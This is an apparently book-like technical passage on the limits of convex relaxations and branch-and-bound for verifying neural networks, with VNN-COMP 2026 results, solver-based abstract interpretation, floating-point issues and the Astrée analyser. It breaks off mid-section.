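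The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, computes the absolute value of x, so its outputs fill [0, 1]. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so interval analysis gives each unit the range [0, 1] and the sum the range [0, 2]. The analysis therefore returns "unknown" for the requirement that f is at most 1.5, even though f satisfies it. The intervals do not record that x and −x are never both positive, so the analysis allows both units to equal 1 at once.

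Convex relaxations preserve part of the link by describing how each unit's output y depends on its input v. If v lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation uses three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, and y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality describes the line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph. Together the inequalities enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A unit that is either on for all permitted inputs or off for all of them is already linear and needs no approximation.

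In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the third inequality becomes y ≤ (v + 1)/2. One unit is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the other at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1 for every x, so f is at most 1. Neither unit is negative, so f is at least 0, and the triangle relaxation gives the exact range [0, 1].

Splitting the input at 0 also works. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Even interval analysis then gives [0, 1] on each half.

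For a whole network, the triangle inequalities and the equations for the weighted sums form a linear program. The verifier must first find the bounds l and u for each unit, and finding the tightest bounds that the relaxation allows requires solving more linear programs. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may have millions of units, so faster methods are needed.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

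A zonotope describes each value as a linear expression in shared error terms that each lie between −1 and 1. In the example, the input is x = e₁. A ReLU unit whose input v lies between −1 and 1 has an output between v/2 and v/2 + ½, so we write the output as v/2 + ¼ + e/4, where e is a new error term. The outputs of the two units are then e₁/2 + ¼ + e₂/4 and −e₁/2 + ¼ + e₃/4. In their sum, the e₁ terms cancel and leave ½ + e₂/4 + e₃/4, which lies between 0 and 1.

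Linear bound propagation instead gives each unit one upper line and one lower line. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is y ≥ λv, usually with λ equal to 0 or 1. The method finds an upper bound on the network's output as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unit with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
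3. Write the result as a weighted sum of the units in the layer before, and repeat the replacement.
4. When only the network's inputs remain, choose the end of each input's range that makes the bound largest.

Salman and colleagues show that several zonotope methods are equivalent to linear bounds whose upper and lower lines have the same slope. CROWN and DeepPoly allow different slopes and can give better results, though not on every network. The table shows the methods' results on three small networks with x between −1 and 1. The last network subtracts one unit from an identical copy, so its output is always 0.

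| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | x + 2ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds with λ = 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−½, ½] |
| Triangles | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−½, ½] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |

The first two networks compute the same function, but intervals and linear bounds each give different results for the two. As with ordinary programs, the precision of the analysis depends on how the network is written.

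### The maximum of two numbers

Intervals, zonotopes, linear bounds and triangles are single-neuron relaxations because they approximate each ReLU unit separately. None can be more precise than the triangle relaxation with its linear program solved exactly. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier and prove that a family of methods based on the dual optimisation problem has the same limit.

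*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the triangle relaxation is imprecise even for the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU's output to be as high as (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the network's output is then (x + y + 1)/2, which equals 1.5 when x and y are both 1, although the true maximum is 1.

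They prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. A finite network divides the input plane into finitely many regions, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighbourhood in which every unit either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that neighbourhood, a network with a single ReLU unit can replace the whole network without making the triangle analysis less precise. This simpler network must have the form y + ReLU(x − y), up to shifting and scaling, so its bound is too high, and the original network's bound must be too high as well. The theorem applies to networks required to give exact bounds on every box of inputs, however small.

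A relaxation can get past this barrier by using several inputs together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one unit at a time, but it uses the individual inputs to the unit's weighted sum as well as the sum itself. For the maximum, this gives a new inequality, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x and y are both at most 1. Adding y to both sides proves that the output is at most 1.

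Multi-neuron relaxations describe several units jointly. For the last network in the table, a joint description includes the fact that the two units are always equal, which gives the exact output of 0.

### The universal convex barrier

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the most precise layer-by-layer convex relaxation is incomplete, meaning that it does not always give exact bounds. This relaxation describes all the units in a layer jointly by computing the convex hull of the layer's possible input-output pairs.

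Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer has two units:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using four more ReLU units.

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the triangle, the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On each spike, one of u₁ and u₂ is 0 and contributes 1 to the output. The true minimum is therefore 1.

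The set of possible pairs is not convex. Its convex hull contains the straight line between the tips of the spikes, including its midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces this pair, but if one did, the output would be 0. The computed lower bound is therefore at most 0. If the output is required to be at least 0.5, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network meets the requirement.

Once (1, 1) has entered the description, later layers cannot correct the error. A layer-by-layer relaxation relates only the values of neighbouring layers, and to be sound, the constraints for a later layer must allow every value that the earlier constraints allow. The same loss of precision occurs in the analysis of ordinary programs, where combining the best description of each step may not give the best description of the whole program.

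The error can be made as large as we like by scaling the output. Multiplying it by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000, while the computed bound is still at most 0. Mao and colleagues show that the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the network's true range. Their proof uses a first layer that maps an input x in [−1, 1] to u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(1 − x). The expression u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1) is 0 for every pair (u₁, u₂) the layer can output, but it equals ¼ at (½, 1), which lies in the convex hull of those pairs. A ReLU network can closely approximate a large multiple of this expression, so its true outputs stay near 0 while the computed range becomes very large.

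Relaxing several layers together does not remove the barrier either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Suppose a network consists of two parts with ten layers in total, and a relaxation can handle half of the layers together. Inserting 12 layers that copy their input between the two parts gives a 22-layer network that computes the same function. The relaxation can now cover 11 layers at a time, too few to span the copying layers and connect the two parts. The same construction works for any fixed fraction below 1, and a similar result holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. The tightest relaxation of the whole network would give exact bounds, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that computing it is no easier than exact verification.

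Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier, and they have formalised their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check them. The barrier means that every such relaxation fails on some network, though not necessarily on all networks, and a verifier could easily detect and delete layers that only copy their input. Trained networks may still have the underlying problem because ReLU layers often turn convex sets into non-convex ones.

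### Rewriting the network

One way to recover exact bounds is to change the network without changing its outputs. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any ReLU network and any fixed convex polytope of inputs, adding a few units at the end is enough to make the best layer-by-layer relaxation exact. The new units clip the output to its true range. In the two-input example this range is [1, 2], so the output z becomes

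1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(z − 2).

This leaves every real output unchanged, and the relaxation can prove that the result is never below 1. But choosing the constants requires knowing the true range, which the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues therefore do not consider the construction practical.

They present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but clipping can also make interval analysis more precise for one fixed input region. In the earlier example, interval analysis gives f the range [0, 2] when x is between −1 and 1. The clipped network 1 − ReLU(1 − f) has the same outputs as f, and interval analysis gives it the exact range [0, 1]. When x is between −0.1 and 0.1, however, interval analysis gives the clipped network the range [0, 0.2], while the true range is [0, 0.1].

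Multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage when a single network must give exact bounds on every box. For the maximum of two numbers, a joint relaxation of the network y + ReLU(x − y) gives such bounds, but Baader and colleagues proved that no network does so under the triangle relaxation.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also leave the network unchanged and divide the problem into smaller parts, as in the split at 0. Branch and bound does this automatically. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, set out the general algorithm for a requirement of the form g(x) ≥ 0, where g(x) is computed from the network's input and output:

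1. Put the whole input region on a list.
2. If the list is empty, report that the network meets the requirement. Otherwise, take a part off the list.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on g for that part, using any sound relaxation.
4. If the upper bound is negative, report a violation, because every input in the part is a counterexample.
5. If the lower bound is at least 0, the part is safe, so go back to step 2.
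6. Otherwise, split the part, put the pieces on the list and go back to step 2.

The algorithm is sound whatever relaxation it uses, but whether it always terminates depends on how it splits. Boetius and colleagues describe the version that halves the range of an input as complete even with interval bounds, but it can run forever in borderline cases, as can the similar procedure for smooth networks. For example, if g(x) is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), each halving of a positive interval halves the error, but the lower bound never reaches 0.

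The other option is to split on whether a chosen ReLU unit is on or off. This splitting always ends, because linear programming gives an exact answer once every unit is fixed. It also suits networks with many inputs, since halving the range of each pixel once in a 784-pixel image would produce about 10^236 parts.

In the two-input example, splitting on the two units of the first layer is enough to prove that the output is at least 1. The split gives four parts, and the triangle relaxation proves the bound on each. The verifier does not have to split on the four later units, because relaxing them does not loosen the lower bound.

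In the worst case, a network with n units needs 2^n parts, which is no better than checking every on/off pattern. Mao and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the maximum of d numbers by comparing them one after another. Each split leaves the maximum of one fewer number to bound, and single-neuron relaxations cannot bound it exactly until every unit is fixed. With these relaxations, exact bounds therefore take 2^(d−1) parts, or about a billion for 31 numbers. A suitable multi-neuron relaxation needs no splits. More generally, they prove that, under their stopping rules, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation, though each part may take much longer to process.

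The verifiers that have led recent competitions are based on branch and bound. Some process many parts of the input region at once on graphics processors. A search that stops early can still be useful, because the parts it has settled give bounds on how often the network fails. If inputs are uniformly distributed over the region, and the verifier has proved 97% of it safe and 1% unsafe, the probability of a failure is between 1% and 3%. Boetius and colleagues use this approach to verify requirements about probabilities, such as fairness between groups of people.

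### Training for verifiability

Developers can also train a network so that a simple relaxation is precise enough. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error on each training example. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss over a whole region around the example:

1. Take a training image and the set of all images that differ from it by at most the permitted amount per pixel.
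2. Use a relaxation to bound the network's score for each class over this set.
3. Calculate the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

Training therefore favours weights that make the network robust and let the relaxation prove it. The training process doesn't need to be trusted, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. Relaxation-based training can also speed up exact verifiers. Salman and colleagues report that one exact verifier was fast on networks trained with a linear relaxation but much slower on normally trained ones.

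Training a network to be verifiable with a relaxation lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, since the weights must satisfy the relaxation as well as fit the data. Surprisingly, training with intervals has usually worked better than training with more precise relaxations. Baader and colleagues cite an explanation by Nikola Jovanović and others, who found that effective training depends on the continuity and sensitivity of the bound on the loss, and that only intervals did well on both. Baader and colleagues expect tighter relaxations could produce better networks if researchers overcame these difficulties. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations but leave practical methods for future work.

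### Networks that intervals can certify

Certified training can succeed only if accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that they do. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error δ greater than 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and for every box of inputs in the region, the interval bounds computed for the network are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

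The proof cuts the function's graph into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Each network is a sum of "bumps", functions that equal 1 on a block of a fine grid and fall to 0 just outside it. Clipping keeps the interval for each slice between 0 and 1, so no slice can add more error than its own height. The construction ensures that at most four slices contribute error, however many there are.

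If a trained network is robust, the theorem implies that there is a second network with nearly the same outputs, and that interval analysis can prove this second network robust wherever the scores are separated by a large enough margin. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

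These results are compatible with the barriers because they allow a small error and a free choice of network. The universal convex barrier concerns verifiers that must handle every network they receive, and a different network for the same function may cause no difficulty. The theorem about the maximum allows any network but requires exact bounds. Similarly, no ReLU network for the absolute value gives exact interval bounds on every interval, but for any positive error, there is a network whose bounds stay within that error.

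Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that intervals cannot fully certify any classification network on a certain set of three points on a line, if the regions around the points may extend until they almost touch. A continuous network's score must pass through 0 between two classes, so the margin shrinks to 0 as the regions approach each other. If a fixed gap separates the regions, the score can keep a fixed margin on each one, and the approximation theorem then guarantees that a certifiable network exists.

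That network may need more than one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider the points 2, 4, 6, … with alternating labels, and require the classification to stay the same within a distance α of each point. They prove that interval analysis cannot certify any network with one hidden layer if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up, although such a network can classify them all robustly. For α = ½, this means nine points, even though neighbouring regions are separated by a distance of 1. Each turn in the network's graph requires another hidden unit, which stays on for all points further along in one direction. The slopes of these units largely cancel in the real output, but interval analysis adds up their sizes, so the error grows with the number of turns.

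The approximation theorem also does not give a practical way to find a certifiable network. The size of the construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Wang and colleagues argue that no efficient construction exists. If an algorithm could quickly convert any network into one with tight interval bounds, a single interval analysis of the new network would give the approximate range of the original. For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, they show that finding this range with an error below ½ is harder than any NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption. An error of at most ½ is trivial to achieve by always answering ½.

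This hardness result concerns converting a given network, whereas certified training only needs to find some accurate network that the verifier can certify. If training doesn't find one, the network may have been too small or the optimisation may have failed. In 2019, Baader, Mirman and Vechev left open how large such networks must be and how hard they are to find with standard training methods.

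## Experiments on how much precision approximations lose

A worst-case theorem shows that a method fails on some network or program, but not how often it fails on the systems people build. Experiments can measure this on a chosen sample. Some count the properties that a verifier proves, and others count the impossible states that an approximation includes. The results depend heavily on who chose the sample and how.

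### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover thirteen tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

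The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances and NeuralSAT 2,637.

The 94% is not an estimate for neural networks in general. A benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. Other choices made the sample harder to verify. For three image benchmarks, the proposers removed instances that a simple linear relaxation could prove. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. It changes units that were always on or always off so that they can switch.

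### Bounds with and without splitting

One competitor, SuperSimple, shows how much precision a relaxation loses without branch and bound. It searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds for the whole input region and returns "unknown" if those bounds do not prove the property. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
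|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 |
| Cersyve (safety of control systems) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA (image classification) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classification) | 60 | 27 | 11 | 0 |

ACAS Xu gives the clearest comparison because α,β-CROWN solved every instance. The linear bounds proved only 54 of the 139 true properties (39%), and splitting proved the rest. The linear bounds proved none of the CIFAR-100 instances, largely because the proposers had removed those that such bounds could prove. On the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple proved 21 instances, and splitting added only four.

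The ACAS Xu results also show how much verifiers have improved. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs. In the original 2017 experiments, instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but these networks do not come close to it.

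Other networks of moderate size remain difficult. Konstantin Kaulen built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark from instances that had previously taken α,β-CROWN varying amounts of time, including 18 that it had not solved in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the benchmark's 60 instances unsolved.

### Certified accuracy

The certified accuracy of an image classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Kaulen measured it for six networks trained to be verifiable, testing each on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger images in 200 classes. A perturbation of 2/255 allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

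| Images and perturbation | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
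| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column is the sum of the previous two and corresponds to accuracy under attack. If every run that did not time out ended in a proof or a counterexample, the sum is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier found no harmful change. The network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and this sum.

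The first network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide version's is between 60.28% and 74.61%, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. With the larger perturbation, the bounds are less than 1.5 percentage points apart. The low certified accuracy there is mainly due to the networks themselves, since the verifier found counterexamples for about a fifth of all images.

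Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computation without producing an answer. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for training robust networks, because a developer gains little from a better network if nobody can prove it is better.

Each proof covers far more images than testing could. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so up to 5^3,072, or about 10^2,147, digital images lie within 2/255 of it. The proof does not cover images further away, including new photographs of the same object.

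### The largest networks

The number of parameters (weights and constants) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. The winner's total score implies that it solved at least one of them, but it may have done so by finding a counterexample rather than a proof.

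Some other large networks had very few inputs. One benchmark contains image generators, each joined to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which makes splitting the input region practical. α,β-CROWN proved the property in eight of 21 instances and found counterexamples in 12. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters and two inputs, but most of their weights are zero.

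The two image transformers in the competition were much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one to make verification easier. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the property to be verified is robustness to changes of 1/255.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as either image transformer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion.

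The competition does include a benchmark about language, safeNLP, but the verified networks are small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. The benchmark's designers prepared each property as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the dataset and generate variants with the same meaning, for example by changing characters or words.
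2. Use a language model to convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these lists.
4. Require the classifier to give the same correct answer everywhere in the box.

A proof therefore covers every point in the box, but not the language model that turns sentences into points. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. This would guarantee the filter's decision on certain inputs, but not the larger system's behaviour.

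### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA each did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times. Agate's developer attributes its result partly to a late bug that damaged its counterexamples, so these totals are not counts of false proofs.

The final ranking does not fully reflect these errors, because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. NeuralSAT finished fourth, but without this limit it would have lost 14,100 points for its errors.

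The competition can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports that a property holds if the values it found do not violate it. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. On the image generators, SobolBox still received credit for nine proofs, one more than any of the leading verifiers, because nobody had a counterexample to the ninth property.

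Two benchmarks address this by using instances with known answers. SAT ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks, much like the network that counts true clauses. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that every instance in the previous year's version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably revealed a bug.

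Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Users would then need to trust only a proof checker and not the whole verifier, as with proof-carrying code.

### Computing the best operation with a solver

For ordinary programs, researchers can compare an abstract domain's best description with the exact set of possible states if they can compute both. Symbolic abstraction computes the best description by taking a logical formula for a piece of code and finding the most precise description in the domain that covers every solution of the formula.

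*Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas that describe code without loops, in which each variable has a fixed number of bits. There are finitely many states, so the undecidability theorems do not apply. For intervals, the task is to find the smallest and largest value of each variable. For example, if x and y are at least 0 and their sum is at most 5, four optimisations give the interval [0, 5] for both.

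A solver that determines whether a formula has a solution can find a maximum one bit at a time:

1. Check that the formula has a solution.
2. Check whether it still has one if the leftmost bit is 1. If so, fix that bit at 1, and otherwise at 0.
3. Do the same for each further bit, keeping the earlier bits fixed.

Suppose we want the maximum value of x, an even 3-bit number that is at most 5. The first bit can be 1, because 4 is a solution. The second must then be 0, since 6 and 7 are too large, and the third must be 0, since 5 is odd. The maximum is therefore 4. A 32-bit number takes at most 33 checks instead of 2^32, though each check may be slow because satisfiability is NP-complete.

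Treating several instructions as one formula avoids the loss of precision that occurs when an analyser combines the best steps for individual instructions. For the earlier expression 1/(x − x + 1), the formula records that both occurrences of x are equal, so the solver finds that the denominator is always 1. The formula also accounts for overflow, where adding 1 to the largest machine integer can give the smallest. A loop still needs an inductive description, because the method covers only one pass through the loop at a time.

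Such calculations are practical only if the solver finishes in time. An analysis may need thousands of them, and richer domains need more optimisations for each one. For 20 variables, intervals require 40 optimisations, while octagons, which also bound the sum and difference of every pair of variables, require 800.

Spear, a tool developed by Wang, Yao and colleagues, runs many of these optimisations at once. It can do this because different maxima do not depend on each other, although the bits of each maximum must be found in order. On formulas from two kinds of security analysis, Spear with eight processor cores solved 45% to 52% more instances than the existing solvers νZ and OptiMathSAT. On average it was 7.4 times as fast as νZ and 5.4 times as fast as OptiMathSAT. These figures measure speed, not precision, because every correct solver that finishes finds the same best description.

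### Counting the impossible states

Zheng and Yao (2026), in *Analyzing the Analyzers*, measure the precision of best descriptions by counting states. They define precision as

number of real states / number of states in the description.

In one example, x and y are positive 3-bit numbers whose product is at most 6. There are 14 such pairs. The best intervals are [1, 6] for both variables and allow 36 pairs, so the precision is 14/36, or 39%. The best octagon allows 27 pairs, which raises the precision to 52%.

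The experiment used 2,006 formulas that two program analysers, CBMC and KINT, had generated from a standard collection of test programs. The median formula had 2^112 solutions, far too many to list, so Zheng and Yao used algorithms that count solutions without listing them. They compared four domains, which were intervals, octagons, zones and known bits. Zones bound each variable and the difference between each pair of variables. Known bits record whether each bit is always 0, always 1 or unknown.

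| Domain | Average precision | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 76.1% | 0.48 s | 5.58 s |
| Zones | 76.6% | 0.76 s | 36.62 s |
| Octagons | 77.2% | 4.65 s | 67.98 s |
| Known bits | 85.7% | 1.49 s | 6.99 s |

The times include both finding the best description and counting its states. Octagons are always at least as precise as intervals, but here they gained only 1.1 percentage points on average and took about 12 times as long. The precision of octagons fell to 76.6% without the bounds on sums, 76.3% without the bounds on differences, and 24.0% without the bounds on single variables.

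Known bits did best, perhaps because the formulas often came from low-level code that sets and tests individual bits. But they are not always better than intervals. For the set {0, 2, 4, 6}, known bits are exact because the last bit is always 0, while the interval [0, 6] also includes 1, 3, and 5. For {3, 4}, the interval is exact, but the binary forms 011 and 100 differ in every bit, so known bits allow all eight 3-bit numbers. Zheng and Yao suggest combining the two domains.

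Zheng and Yao excluded 1,094 of their initial 3,100 formulas because counting the solutions took too long, so the sample leaves out many of the harder cases. The results also concern the best description of code without loops. A working analyser may lose more precision through faster operations, step-by-step analysis and widening. Zheng and Yao say that their method could measure this too, but leave it for future work.

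A high precision score also does not guarantee few false alarms. Suppose a 32-bit integer x can have any value except 0. The best interval adds only one impossible value to more than four billion real ones, so its precision is almost 100%. But that value is 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm if the program divides by x. Conversely, a loose description may be enough for a safety proof. Octagons may be useful in practice despite their small average gain, because a proof may depend on a single relation such as "the index is less than the array's length".

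### Proofs over real numbers and floating-point computation

The bit-vector formulas describe machine integers exactly, including overflow. Neural network verifiers usually model networks using real numbers, but the networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding after each operation can invalidate a proof.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. The common 32-bit format stores 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2^24 it can represent only even integers. Consider the network

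f(x) = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24, with x between 0.5 and 1.

Over the real numbers, f(x) equals x, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.25. But in 32-bit arithmetic, x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24 for every permitted x, so the network always outputs 0. A verifier that calculates in 64 bits would not detect this error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the same failure occurs with 256 in place of 2^24.

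The order of operations also affects the result. Computing (x + 2^24) − 2^24 gives 0, while x + (2^24 − 2^24) gives x. Graphics processors and software libraries may add terms in different orders, so two machines can produce different outputs from the same weights and input.

Rounding in the verifier can also make a proof unsound. If the verifier rounds the upper end of an interval down, the interval may leave out a value it should contain. A careful implementation always rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool, but only when it runs on a CPU, not a GPU.

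A verifier can cover the running network by treating rounding errors as part of the over-approximation. For a weighted sum of n terms, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the difference between the computed and the exact sum to

nu/(1 − nu) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. The bound holds for every order of addition, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format. With 3,072 terms whose sizes add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.002. Later layers can enlarge this error, so the verifier must carry it through the network with the other bounds. If the proof leaves a larger margin than the total error, it also holds for the running network. In the example above, the formula allows an error of about 2 in the first sum, so a verifier that used it would correctly refuse to certify the network.

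Rounding also made it difficult to judge the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 when the input is between 0 and 1. The property is true, but the tolerance might allow the input 1.00001 as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both would be right under the rules.

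In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet its conditions exactly and computed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. A tool still receives full points for a counterexample whose output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 10^−4, but that counterexample does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle the borderline cases, because the standard program also rounds and another implementation might give a different answer.

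## Approximate verifiers in deployed software

Deployed software shows what happens when an approximate verifier checks programs before they are used, whereas benchmarks show only how often verifiers succeed on a chosen sample. Airbus has used the static analyser Astrée on flight-control code since 2004, and since 2014 the Linux kernel has run a verifier on small programs that users ask it to load. Both tools address questions that are undecidable for programs in general and can fail to prove that a safe program is safe.

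### Astrée and flight-control code

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001. It analyses C programs and tries to prove that they can never produce a run-time error, such as a division by zero, an array index out of bounds or an arithmetic overflow. An arithmetic overflow led to the destruction of the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019). Astrée is designed to report every possible error of these kinds but occasionally raises false alarms, a design that École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* attributes to undecidability.

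The programs have an unusually simple form. Engineers specify a control system as a block diagram, and a tool translates it into C. The program repeats one loop that reads inputs, computes and sends outputs, and waits for the next clock tick. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes a family of such programs with up to 132,000 lines. These programs use no recursion, request no extra memory while running and use pointers only to pass arguments to functions.

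General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to the École Normale Supérieure. Even a 1% rate would leave someone 1,000 alarms to examine in a program with 100,000 operations. Blanchet and colleagues therefore tailored their analyser to this family. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so its alarms were presumably false, and traced them back to where the analysis lost precision. If the existing domains could express the missing fact, they refined an operation or the widening. Otherwise, they added a domain. This reduced the number of false alarms on the largest program from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

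Digital filters show why new domains were necessary. A filter computes each output partly from earlier outputs. In an example from the École Normale Supérieure, the next output is 1.5s − 0.7t plus some terms from the input, where s is the last output and t the one before. If an analyser tracks only that s and t lie between −M and M, it must allow the next output to reach 2.2M. So no bounded interval is inductive, and the analyser warns of an overflow.

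The real outputs stay bounded because s and t are linked. Consider the quantity

Q = s² − 1.5st + 0.7t².

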